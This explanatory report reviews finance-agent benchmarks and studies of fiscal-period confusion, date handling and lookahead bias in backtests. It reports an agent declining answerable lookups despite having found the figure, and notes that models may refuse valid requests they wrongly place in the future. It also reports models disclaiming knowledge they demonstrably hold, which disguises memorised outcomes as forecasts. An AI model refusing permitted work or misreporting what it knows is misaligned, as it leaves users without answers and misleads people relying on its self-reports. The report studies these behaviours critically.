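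Vals AI's next version, *Finance Agent v2*, was harder. It has 927 questions, 450 of which form the private set used for the published scores, and it adds a calculator and historical share prices to the agents' tools. On 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first with 65.40%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.59% and GPT-6 Astra 53.54%. The leading score is barely higher than on version 1.1, but models tested on both versions scored much lower on version 2. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 64.37% to 51.51%, and DeepSeek V4 from 60.39% to 44.08%. Vals AI has since replaced version 2 with version 2.1.

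Each question in version 2 has a list of weighted checks, some of which are "dealbreakers". An answer that fails a dealbreaker gets no credit, and any other answer gets credit according to the checks it passes. The main score averages this credit over three runs, so a score of 65.40% does not mean that 65.40% of the answers were correct. Under a stricter rule that gives credit only to answers that pass every check, the best score was 55.79%.

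In one published example, the agent had to determine whether the health insurer Centene owed a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and in which year it came closer to owing one. US insurers must pay rebates if they spend less than 80% or 85% of their premium income on medical care, depending on the type of plan. In an answer that passed every check, the agent divided Centene's 2020 medical costs of $86.3 billion by its premiums of $100.1 billion and got 86.2%, just above the higher minimum. If it had added income from services to the premiums, it would have calculated 83.1% and might have concluded that Centene owed a rebate. All these figures come from the company's filings, so tracing them to their source would not have revealed the mistake.

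Accuracy also depends on the type of work. The highest scores by category were 84.8% for earnings analysis and 81.8% for general calculations, but 52.0% for comparisons of similar companies and 34.5% for financial models. An analyst should therefore expect far fewer errors when an agent summarizes a quarter's results than when it values a company.

An agent can lose a point without making a false claim. It may have left out an observation that a skilled analyst would include, rounded a number too coarsely, or exceeded the two-hour limit. In one valuation task, a small model's figures were close to the expected ones but not enough to earn credit. The published scores don't separate such cases from invented or misdated figures, so even the newest results show only how often agents fall short of a good answer.

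### One model with different evidence

How much can the information supplied to a model change its result? Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *FinTradeBench*, put the same 400 questions to several models and varied the evidence. An expert checked each question. They come from a larger set of 1,400 about companies in the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies listed on that exchange, and cover the years 2015 to 2025. Some concern company accounts, others concern signals from share prices and trading volume, and the rest require both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. These are the average ratings for GPT-5.4-mini:

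| Evidence supplied | All questions | Price-signal questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.81 | 2.06 |
| Filings and raw price data, as the question requires | 2.98 | 2.41 |
| Calculated indicators, with filings where relevant | 4.69 | 4.44 |
| Raw price data and a tool that calculates indicators | 4.57 | 4.61 |
| Only the indicators that an expert selected | 4.88 | 4.77 |

The researchers used a different grading procedure for the first two rows, so the scores on either side of the increase from 2.98 to 4.69 are not strictly comparable. The last three rows are comparable with each other. GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.19 points when it received only the relevant indicators instead of all of them, and the weaker Llama-4-Scout gained 0.65. So models lose points by choosing the wrong evidence, even after the calculations are done.

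Retrieved filings didn't reliably improve answers about company accounts. GPT-5.4-mini's answers to these questions were rated 3.20 without filings and 3.06 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its training text may have contained some of the answers, since all the questions concern past events. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but their own explanation is that models struggle to pick out the relevant facts from a filing and combine them.

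Sometimes the question contains the false claim. Agrawal and colleagues asked four leading models whether Nvidia's "pullback" in July 2025 was a buying opportunity. Nvidia's shares had not pulled back that month, but three models accepted the premise and recommended buying. This matters for trading agents because the model bases its recommendation on an event that didn't happen. The paper includes similar examples but doesn't measure how often models make this mistake.

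### Incomplete, wrong and declined answers

The invented company from the beginning earned 2.50 per share in 2024 and 3 in 2025. Suppose a user asks how its earnings changed and why, and an agent replies only that they rose by 20%. This answer is true but incomplete. *Fin-RATE* would probably count it as partial, which would lower the published accuracy. Vals AI might give it partial credit if the growth rate were the only dealbreaker, but it would get no credit under the stricter rule. In *FinTradeBench*, it could get a high rating for accuracy and a low one for completeness.

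Tests also differ in how close a number has to be to count as correct. Shah and colleagues, who asked about annual revenue, accepted any figure within 10% of the true one. By that standard, earnings of 3.25 would be correct for 2025. Vals AI tightened its tolerances for version 2, so some answers that used to pass now fail.

Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If an agent gets each figure right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, a report with 20 figures has a 33% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). The same agent could therefore have an error rate of 2% in a test that scores each figure and 33% in a test that scores whole reports.

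Error rates from tests without documents, such as SimpleQA, are a poor guide to how often agents that can look up filings are wrong. For example, Kang and Liu found in 2023 that Llama-2 made up share prices when answering from memory but wrote correct database queries once it had a tool and an example.

Accuracy alone also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals. Under Vals AI's all-pass rule, an agent that gives 35 false answers to 100 questions scores the same as one that replies 35 times that it could not find the information. A firm choosing between them would need separate counts of wrong and declined answers, such as those SimpleQA reports.

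## Why do agents mix up fiscal periods, dates and the order of events?

In *FinRetrieval*, the January 2026 test of agents that fetch financial data, the most accurate agent answered 46 of 500 questions wrongly and confused the period in 29 of them. It could understand which months a question meant and still request data under a label that the database used for other months. Agents also make date errors unrelated to labels, such as treating a full year's growth as one quarter's.

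### The period and the publication date

The difference between a figure's period and its publication date matters little when only one figure exists for the period. Today, an agent that ignores the publication date will still correctly report the 2025 earnings of the invented company introduced at the beginning.

Restatements, which correct results a company has already published, and revised guidance create several figures for the same period. Suppose the small company reported second-quarter revenue of $48.3 million in August 2019 and corrected it to $45.1 million in March 2020.

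| Figure | Period it describes | Publication date | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per share | 2025 | February 2026 | 3 |
| First guidance for earnings per share | 2026 | February 2026 | 3.60 |
| Revised guidance | 2026 | March 2026 | 3.20 |
| Revenue as first reported | Second quarter of 2019 | August 2019 | $48.3 million |
| Revenue as restated | Second quarter of 2019 | March 2020 | $45.1 million |

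The right revenue figure depends on the question. An analysis of how the company performed needs the corrected figure of $45.1 million, but one of why investors bought the shares in September 2019 needs $48.3 million, because the correction did not exist yet. The corrected figure may also appear only in a later report, which includes it for comparison, so an agent that opens just the 2019 report would miss it. A database therefore has to record both the period and the publication date, and the agent has to determine which of them its request refers to.

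### One fiscal year with two labels

Each question in *FinRetrieval* asks for a single number from the database of Daloopa, a company that collects figures from filings, earnings releases and investor presentations. *FinRetrieval* compares 14 configurations. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each ran with web search alone and with the database as well, using basic and extended reasoning in each case. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran only with the database. The table shows the share of correct answers.

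| Model | Database, extended | Database, basic | Web search, extended | Web search, basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.8% | 88.0% | 19.8% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.6% | 86.6% | 69.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 80.2% | 70.8% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0% | 81.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 90.8% with the database and only 19.8% without it. Most of its failures without the database came from giving up rather than making false claims. In 55% of cases, it found relevant information but kept searching until it ran out of time or declined to answer. OpenAI's agent did this in 8% of cases and Google's in less than 1%. In one example, a search result contained the revenue for the right quarter, $45.2 billion, but Claude replied that it could not verify the figure. Its search tool also returned only short extracts, while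 the other two could open whole pages and read tables in PDF files. If the 55% refers to all 500 questions, at most about a quarter of Claude's answers contained a wrong figure.

Both researchers work for Daloopa, and their finding that database access matters more than the choice of model favors the company's product. The test also gave the database an advantage, because both the questions and the correct answers came from Daloopa's records.

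The period errors arose when agents requested data. An agent first looks up the company's identifier, then searches for the right series of figures, then requests a period by its label. The tool descriptions did not explain these labels well enough. One question was about revenue for the fiscal year from April 2022 to March 2023. The agent requested 2023, the year in which the period ended, but Daloopa labels fiscal years by the year they start, in this case 2022, so the agent received real revenue figures for the wrong year.

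In another case, an agent confused the period that guidance covered with the period in which it was announced. The researchers asked for the low end of the revenue forecast that the software company Domo gave on March 11, 2021, for the first quarter of its fiscal 2022. The correct answer was $56.5 million, but the agent requested the first quarter of 2022 and got $60 million, which came from a later announcement. Daloopa files guidance under the period in which the company announces it, so the right label was fiscal 2020. In a backtest set in March 2021, the $60 million figure would have given the agent information that was not yet available.

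Agents can also get quarters wrong. Smith & Wesson's fiscal year ends in April, so the fourth quarter of its fiscal 2015 ended in April 2015. An agent that requested the calendar fourth quarter got data for October to December. The researchers give January to March as the correct match, although the fiscal quarter ran from February to April. The database seems to use the closest calendar quarter, so even the correct label can be a month off. In another case, Daloopa filed Marriott Vacations' full-year total of $656 million in timeshare contract sales under the fourth quarter of 2020, so a request for the full year did not return it.

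Across the eight configurations with the database, period confusion caused 213 of the agents' 501 errors. The researchers blame undocumented labels rather than poor reasoning. Their claim is more credible because they are criticizing their employer's tools, but they did not test it by documenting the labels and rerunning the questions.

### Fourth-quarter growth without a nine-month report

Clear labels don't prevent every period error. Companies report cash flow during the year as a running total since the start of the fiscal year, and the annual report contains the total for all twelve months. As with revenue, anyone who needs the fourth quarter has to subtract. Suppose a company's operating cash flow, in millions of dollars, was as follows:

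| | Full year | First nine months | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous year | 100 | 76 | 100 − 76 = 24 |
| Latest year | 120 | 84 | 120 − 84 = 36 |
| Growth | 20% | 10.5% | 50% |

Cash flow grew by 20% over the year, from 100 to 120, but by 50% in the fourth quarter. The annual report shows the two yearly totals side by side, so an agent that has only that report might give 20% as the fourth-quarter growth. Fourth-quarter growth cannot be calculated from the yearly totals alone. If the nine-month totals had been 70 in the previous year and 94 in the latest, fourth-quarter cash flow would have fallen by 13%, from 30 to 26, while cash flow for the year would still have grown by 20%.

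*Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers this situation in FinIndices, a July 2026 test based on the full financial statements of 829 listed companies under Chinese accounting standards. Some questions deliberately omit a report that the calculation needs. One asks for the growth of Deshi Shares' operating cash flow in the fourth quarter of 2023. The model receives the growth formula and the annual report, which lists 105.9 million yuan for 2023 and 4.6 million for 2022, but neither nine-month report. The correct answer is "insufficient information", but a model that used the annual figures would calculate growth of about 2,200%.

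Tong and colleagues call this substitution a frequent failure, but the published scores combine unanswerable questions with answerable ones, so they don't show how often it happens. The models also had no way to look for the missing report. An agent with access to filings should fetch it and calculate the answer.

The overall scores come from 640 questions, of which 483 require a single value and 157 require a table. The researchers asked each question with and without the formula.

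| Model | One value, with formula | One value, without | Table, with formula | Table, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5% | 58.2% | 72.8% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |

A table earns credit only if every value in it is correct. Tables average nearly eight values, so a model that got each value right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get only about 67% of tables right. The researchers attribute the lower table scores to the mental effort of filling in a rigid format, but strict scoring could explain much of the difference.

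The format of an answer may affect which date a model uses. When asked for the annual growth of a company's net assets as a single value, a model correctly used the balance from the same date a year earlier. In a table for another company, it used the balance from the start of the year, which was in the next column, and reported a fall of 3.25% instead of 4.22%. The two questions concern different companies and reports, so the format may not be the only reason for the error.

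Some questions require calculations across several periods, such as the total for the latest twelve months. An analyst calculates this total by adding the current year-to-date figure to the last annual figure and subtracting the year-to-date figure from a year earlier. In the cash-flow example, the twelve months up to the end of the latest nine-month period come to 84 + 100 − 76 = 108. Among single-value questions with formulas, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 10 to 17 percentage points lower on those that combined several periods than on similar questions without that step. On the table questions, however, both models scored higher when the task involved several periods, so the test does not show that such calculations are always harder.

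Some of the published examples also contain problems. In one twelve-month calculation, the three expense totals add up to 39.18 million yuan, but the official answer is 36.06 million. Tong and colleagues mention an adjustment without showing it, so a model that followed the printed formula would be marked wrong. In another example, a model reported that a company's quarterly gross profit grew by 202.25% instead of 58.49%. The model more likely used the wrong measure than the wrong period, because 202.25% is exactly how much the company's operating profit grew that quarter. Tong and colleagues claim that the model compared the quarter with a nine-month total from the previous year, but a larger starting figure would have made growth look lower.

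### News that came after the price move

An agent can put events in the wrong order even if it has the right date for each. In the example from the beginning, it blames a March guidance cut for a February fall in the share price. This could happen when an agent searches for news about the company and receives articles sorted by relevance. If the bad news seems to explain the fall, the agent may write that explanation without comparing the dates.

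To put events in order, an agent sometimes needs their times as well as their dates. If a company publishes its results after the stock market closes on Tuesday, the results cannot explain a fall in its share price during Tuesday's trading, even though both have the same date. Rumors or leaks can move a price before an announcement, but an agent needs evidence of them to give that explanation.

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested whether models can put events in order. They asked GPT-4.1 for the years of twentieth-century events and kept only the events it dated correctly, so that gaps in its knowledge could not cause sorting errors. They then gave the model shuffled lists of these events to sort, using 20 lists of each length.

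| Events in the list | Lists entirely in order | Pairs in order (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 94% |
| 20 | 0% | 94% |
| 50 | 0% | 91% |
| 100 | 0% | 83% |

The last column is calculated from Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For 20 events, tau was 0.87, so about 94% of the 190 pairs were in the right order and about 12 pairs were not. GPT-4.1 therefore got most of the order right but almost never sorted a long list without a mistake. It did somewhat better when the events were decades or centuries apart. Models also listed all US presidents in order more reliably than they sorted 20 random ones, which suggests they had learned the full list as a sequence.

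GPT-5 sorted lists of every length without an error at medium or high reasoning effort, but at low or minimal effort it made more mistakes as the lists got longer. A firm that lowers reasoning effort to save money could bring these errors back.

These results don't measure how often agents explain price moves with news published afterward. News articles usually carry a date, so an agent doesn't have to remember when something happened, but the events may be only hours apart. GPT-4.1 always sorted two events correctly, which suggests that asking an agent which event came first would prevent simple errors. A summary of a bad quarter may link five or more events, and misplacing one can make an effect look like a cause.

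### When the model assumes an earlier year

Words such as "latest", "current" and "last quarter" depend on today's date, which a model cannot learn from its training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) distinguishes the year a model gives as the current year from the year implied by the associations it has learned from language. After models were trained on example answers, both years were within one year of the end of their training data. Existing methods for updating the stated year did not reliably change the implied year.

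An agent might therefore give the right date when asked and still search for old figures. Suppose a model's training text ends in early 2025 and a user asks in April 2026 for the invented company's latest annual earnings. If the agent searches for the "2024 annual report", it will find 2.50 per share, although the company has since reported 3. A model working from the wrong date may also refuse a valid request because it treats the requested period as being in the future.

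Developers can put today's date in the prompt and tell the agent to look for the newest filing before it chooses a year. Tests with explicit dates, such as the revised one from Vals AI, can hide this problem, which can still occur when users write "last three quarters".

### Dates as pieces of text

A model's tokens may not match the parts of a date. For example, a model may receive 20250312, or March 12, 2025, as "202", "503" and "12". The second piece contains the last digit of the year and the whole month. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, measured how badly different models split dates:

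F = 0.10 × split + 0.10 × lost separators + 0.05 × extra tokens + 0.30 × θ

"Split" is 1 if the model breaks up the year, month or day, and 0 otherwise. "Lost separators" is 1 if slashes or hyphens disappear. The last term, θ, measures how much the tokens differ from a clean division into year, month and day. A score of 0 means the model keeps all the parts intact.

In one study, models answered 6,500 questions about dates. GPT-4o-mini got 71.2% right when dates were written as DD/MM/YYYY and 61.2% without the slashes. Across six models and four historical periods, accuracy tended to be lower when models split dates into more pieces (correlation −0.61). But dates that models split badly also tend to be rare in training text, so the splitting may not cause all of the difference.

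Models can reassemble the pieces of a date as they process the text. Bhatia and colleagues measured how many layers, or stages of processing, it took before a model's internal state showed whether two differently written dates were the same. For dates before 2010, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) needed 4 layers and one with 0.5 billion needed 12. They conclude that larger models reassemble dates sooner. But for dates from 2010 to 2025, the 7-billion model needed 17 layers and a model with 1.5 billion needed 16, so the pattern does not clearly hold for the dates in recent filings.

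A later study suggests that splitting dates matters little in English. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models questions about dates, time zones and the order of events in five languages. In date arithmetic, the correlation between splitting and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. In English, German and Chinese, accuracy depended more on whether a model represents years internally along a straight line, measured by how well a linear formula could recover the year from the model's internal state. The researchers tested mostly small or older models and didn't let them reason step by step, so the results are weak evidence about the best agents of 2026.

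Some dates are ambiguous no matter how a model splits them into tokens. *Date Fragments* includes a question about which date was 10,000 days before 5/4/2025, and it accepts both November 18 and December 17, 1997, because the starting date could be April 5 or May 4. An agent that reads such a date in a spreadsheet has to find out whether the author put the day or the month first.

### How much better labels would help

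The results by fiscal year-end are the best evidence that labels cause many of the errors in *FinRetrieval*. If a company's fiscal year ends in December, its fiscal and calendar labels usually agree. For these companies, Claude Opus 4.5 with the database answered 95.6% of US questions and 95.8% of non-US questions correctly. It answered 11 of 17 questions (65%) correctly for companies whose year ends in March, and 33 of 42 (79%) for those whose year ends in September. The March and September groups are small and the companies may differ in other ways, but the model and tools were the same.

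Removing all 29 period errors would raise the best configuration's accuracy from 90.8% to 96.6%, close to its results for companies with December year-ends. Poor labeling therefore probably explains most of this agent's period errors when it looks up single figures. Documentation would be an easy fix, and a program could check whether the months in the question and the answer match.

The agent still shares some of the responsibility. It had web search, so it could have checked one database figure against an annual report to learn how the labels work, as a careful analyst would with an unfamiliar database. In some cases, agents that used extended reasoning found the correct half-year figure but then got the answer wrong by spreading that figure across calendar periods. Better labels would not have prevented this error, because the agents already had the correct answer.

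Labels account for less of the confusion when an agent has to calculate or explain something. In *Fin-RATE*, a model swapped two years even though it had the correct revenue figures. Software that searches filings can also miss the right year altogether. In the cash-flow example, the annual report clearly states that 120 and 100 are totals for twelve months, but the agent still has to recognize that the question is about three months.

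## How does knowledge of later events distort a test on past markets?

The agent that looked up Domo's guidance under the wrong label received a forecast that the company had not yet published. Filtering the database by publication date would have prevented this, but it can't remove what a model learned in training. If a model's training text runs to 2024, it may include how thousands of share prices moved in 2020, so the model's correct predictions in a backtest set in 2020 may come from memory.

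### The condition for a fair forecast

A forecast made at date t may use only what was public at t. Researchers can restrict an agent to documents published by t, but its forecast also depends on the model's parameters. If the training text runs to a later date T, the parameters can hold facts published between t and T. Some researchers therefore hide company names or train models only on text from before the test period.

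Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, state the condition in statistical terms. They split an outcome, such as the next day's return on a share, into two parts:

outcome = expected value + surprise

The expected value is the best forecast that the public information allows, and the surprise is the rest. Nobody could have predicted the surprise at t, so a fair forecast must be uncorrelated with it. A model that remembers outcomes can break this condition. Gao and colleagues describe its forecast as

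forecast = expected value + γ × L × surprise

L is the strength of the model's memory for that company and date, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. γ, also between 0 and 1, is how much remembered outcomes influence the model's forecasts.

Suppose on 31 December 2025, public information supports a forecast of 2.80 per share for the invented company's 2025 earnings. The company later reports 3.00, so the surprise is 0.20. With L = 1 and γ = 0.5, the model forecasts 2.80 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.20 = 2.90. Its error is 0.10, half that of the best forecast based on public information alone. In general, memory multiplies the expected squared error by (1 − γL)², which makes the model look more skilled than it is.

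L describes what the model has stored about later events, and γ describes whether its forecast uses that information. If either is zero, later events do not bias the forecast. A model could have stored every share price from 2020 without biasing a backtest if its forecasts did not use them, so evidence that a model has memorized an outcome does not prove that its forecast is biased.

### A question about Kodak without any news

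Gao and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with a stated knowledge cutoff of December 2023, contains memorized information and whether that information affects its output. They collected 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 US companies from 2012 to 2023. The model rated each headline as good, neutral or bad for the company's share price, which the researchers scored as 1, 0 or −1.

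A separate prompt contained no news, only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date of the next trading day. It asked whether the closing price had gone up or down, and the model had to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The recall score is the sum of the probabilities the model assigned to "up" and "down" just before it answered. It is close to 1 if the model was very likely to answer "up" or "down", and close to 0 if it was very likely to answer "unknown".

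On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. The next day, its shares rose by as much as 318%. When a recall question gave only Kodak's name, symbol and the date July 29, 2020, the model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up". It also rated the news headline as good, but that rating alone would not show that the model remembered the rise, because the headline already mentioned that Kodak's shares had tripled.

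A model could have a high recall score and still be wrong, for example if it answered "up" for every company. The researchers therefore subtracted the probability of "down" from that of "up" and compared the difference with actual returns. In the half of the sample with the higher recall scores, a one-unit increase in this difference was associated with a return 0.31 percentage points higher. In the other half, they found no relationship. The model's answers therefore contain a little information about real price moves. Across the whole sample, a one-standard-deviation change in the difference corresponds to about 3% of the standard deviation of returns.

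To test whether this memory affects the ratings, Gao and colleagues estimated

next-day return = b × rating + c × recall + d × (rating × recall) + company and date effects

Here b is the effect of the rating when the recall score is 0, and b + d is its effect when the score is 1. A positive d means that the ratings predict returns better where the model has more to remember. The estimates were 0.141 for b and 0.162 for d, and d was clearly different from zero (t = 3.64). Returns were therefore 0.14 percentage points higher for a good rating than for a neutral one when the recall score was 0, and 0.30 points higher when it was 1.

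The researchers repeated the test on headlines from 2024, after the stated cutoff. The recall score was below 0.0001 for every one of more than 7,800 questions. The ratings still predicted returns, by 0.44 points per step, compared with 0.21 points in the earlier years. The model therefore seems to get useful information from headlines even when it can't remember the outcomes. The estimate of d was not statistically significant in 2024, which Gao and colleagues treat as confirmation that memory caused the earlier result. But the recall scores barely differed in 2024, so there was almost no variation from which to estimate d.

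Volatile markets could also explain a positive d. The average recall score peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when share prices moved unusually far. Prices may react more strongly to news in such periods, whether or not a model remembers them. The date effects remove each day's average return, but not a stronger reaction to good or bad news. The proof that d reveals contamination assumes that an uncontaminated forecast equals the expected return. A rating cannot equal the expected return, because a headline that should raise the price by 0.2% gets the same 1 as a headline that should raise it by 20%. The result is evidence that memory improved the ratings, but the evidence would be stronger if the regression also let the effect of the rating vary with volatility.

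The evidence is weaker in a second test, in which the model read earnings calls to predict companies' capital spending two quarters later. Only 2.1% of the recall scores were above 0.5, and d barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (t = 2.01).

### Correct answers that GPT-5 labels as guesses

The recall score depends on the model answering "unknown" when it doesn't remember. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell what they remember from what they don't. Its benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, covering monthly economic statistics, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions.

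For each fact, a model first chose from several possible values. A separate prompt listed each value twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as a best guess with the statement "I do not know this value." The researchers measured accuracy on 1,340 facts. They left out numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and they weighted the interest-rate decisions so that always answering "unchanged" would not help. Random guessing would score about 27%.

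One question concerned Intel's closing share price at the end of January 2021. GPT-5 chose the option that it did not know the price, with a guess of $55.51, which was correct. The researchers then told it to assume that the date was December 31, 2020, and to predict the price. It again denied knowing the outcome and chose $55.51. A lucky guess could explain one such case, because there were only four prices to choose from. It cannot explain the overall results:

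| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

Every model was more accurate when it claimed to know a fact, so the claims are informative. But GPT-5 was also right about 61% of the facts it denied knowing, more than twice the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The gap between its accuracy and its claimed knowledge was largest for share prices, where it chose the correct value 59% of the time but claimed to know it 5% of the time. Perhaps it could recognize the exact price among the options but could not have produced it unaided. Even such partial memory could bias a backtest, because a trading strategy often needs only the direction of a price.

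Qian and colleagues used these answers to judge three common safeguards. One is to ask the model about its knowledge and keep only the outcomes for which it reports none. This filter would keep 46% of the facts from before GPT-5's knowledge cutoff, and the model answered 75% of those correctly. Its accuracy on facts from after the cutoff was 33%. The filter worked better with Llama-3.3-70B, whose accuracy on the facts kept was 31%, but the filter discarded 78% of the data.

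Another safeguard is to tell the model to answer as of a past date. With GPT-5, this reduced the share of answers it presented as knowledge from 39% to 1%, while accuracy went from 76% to 75%. The instruction changed how the model labeled its answers but barely changed which values it chose. A backtest would count the correct answers as successful forecasts. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share presented as knowledge rose from 37% to 46%, and accuracy also stayed about the same.

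The third safeguard, testing only on events after the developer's stated cutoff, worked better than the other two. GPT-5's measured knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff. Relying on that cutoff would have excluded usable data but kept later knowledge out of the test. Qian and colleagues still warn against relying on a stated cutoff, because it describes the training text and not what the model retained.

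Gao and colleagues used the same model, Llama-3.3-70B. It kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters after its measured knowledge ended, so a high recall score for 2022 may reflect a false claim to remember. The sharp fall in recall scores after December 2023 is also less conclusive than it looks, because a model that has learned its own cutoff could answer "unknown" for any later date. However, the two tests use different facts, and the model may remember a famous price jump better than a monthly exchange rate. Gao and colleagues' data include 2022 and 2023, so they could run their regression on those years alone. If d were still positive for a period when the model had almost no knowledge, something other than memory would have to explain it.

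### Monthly knowledge profiles

The four large models in Qian and colleagues' test all date from 2025 or earlier. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 9,000 questions, a set they plan to extend every month. The set has 200 questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, covering economic policy, industries, market movements and individual assets in China and the United States. Each question is assigned to the month in which its answer became public and has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

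The models answer the questions without documents, and the researchers plot accuracy by month in what they call a knowledge profile. If accuracy falls significantly, they fit a curve that starts high, declines in a straight line and ends at a low level. They take the first month at the low level as the boundary. To see how precise this date is, they repeat the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions.

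| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of resampled boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

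Both OpenAI models reached the low level later than their stated cutoffs imply. If GPT-6 Astra knew nothing published after April, its low level should have begun in May instead of June. GPT-5.6 Sol's low level began three months later than expected, but the range for its start includes March, the first full month after its cutoff, so the evidence that it knew about later events is weaker.

This seems to contradict Qian and colleagues, who found stated cutoffs generally conservative. They tested older models and defined the end of a model's knowledge differently, as the last quarter in which accuracy was more than halfway between guessing and its earlier level. Li and colleagues place it at the end of the decline. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and reached its low level in June 2026. If the decline were linear, the halfway point would be February 2026, four months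 before the stated cutoff. The later date is safer for a backtest, because at the halfway point the model can still recall half the facts.

Even the later date doesn't guarantee a fair test. The low level can be above 25%, which would mean the model still has some knowledge of later events. The date also depends on the subject. Claude Haiku 5.5's boundary was March 2026 for market movements and August 2026 for economic policy. Developers also sometimes state more than one cutoff. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of its training data.

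### Guessing which texts a model has read

A researcher could try to identify the individual predictions that memory affects, instead of finding one date for the whole model. Membership inference is a method of guessing whether a text was in a model's training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to the text's words. A filter could then discard predictions about days that the training data appears to cover.

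Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard-Alpha*, built such a filter and found that it does not work. They applied five membership tests to seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, using prompts about 50 large US companies from January 2019 to June 2024. The first version of the paper reported large gains from filtering. The revised version withdraws that claim after an audit found errors, and no filter did better than dropping the worst of the seven models.

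The combined score perfectly separated dates before each model's cutoff from dates after it. This was almost guaranteed, because one of its inputs was the time between the date and the cutoff, which already showed which side the date was on. The score also reached its maximum so often that the filter removed nothing for 57% of the combinations of company and date.

The researchers then left out the cutoff and compared the seven models on the same prompt to see whether the membership tests could identify the models whose training period included that date. They measured success as the probability that a test ranks a model that covers the date above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. With raw scores, this probability reached 0.99, but mostly because the scores reflected general differences between the models. A newer model with 7 billion parameters assigns almost any sentence a higher probability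 than the old GPT-2 does, and its training period also includes more of the dates. After the researchers adjusted for each model's usual scores, the probability fell to between 0.49 and 0.54.

One small model, TinyLlama, still scored 0.93, but probably because of gradual changes over the five and a half years rather than memory. If memory were the cause, the difference should be clearest just before and after the model's cutoff, where the texts are otherwise alike. Within three months of the cutoff, the score was 0.38, worse than chance.

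The models were small, and larger ones may memorize more. The prompts were also templates, such as the start of a sentence about Apple's closing price on a given day. The researchers counted a prompt as training text if its date fell before the cutoff, though the exact sentence may never have been in the training data. The study therefore shows that these scores can't be used to identify which dates a small model covers, but it is weaker evidence on whether they could detect a real article in a large model's training data. Roy and colleagues do cite earlier research in which membership inference performed close to chance on ordinary training text.

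Even a perfect membership test would be a poor filter for backtests, because a model can be trained on an article and retain nothing from it, or learn the same outcome from another article. Asking the model to recall the outcome is more direct. Neither method shows whether the model used the outcome in a particular forecast.

### Remembered results and actual forecasts

Li and colleagues compared recall with forecasting for the same companies and quarters. In the recall task, a model received only a company's name and a quarter and had to give the earnings per share. In the forecasting task, it received financial data and company guidance published before the quarter began. They compared two sets of earnings results for each model, those published before its accuracy began to decline and those published after that model's boundary.

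GPT-5.6 Sol recalled 87% of the earlier results and gave a close enough figure for 31% of the later ones. Its average forecasting error rose from 0.14% to 0.30% of the share price. The later quarters were apparently harder to forecast, since the errors of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model that answered the same questions, rose by slightly more. If GPT-5.6 Sol had relied on its memory of the earlier results, its forecasts should have worsened more than the older model's.

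The size of the errors in the earlier periods also suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol did not copy the results it remembered into its forecasts. Qwen3.8-27B recalled only 21% of the results from its own earlier period, yet its average forecasting error was 0.16% of the share price, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.14%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had copied results, the difference should have been much larger. However, the periods differ somewhat, and a test with 50 companies could miss a small effect.

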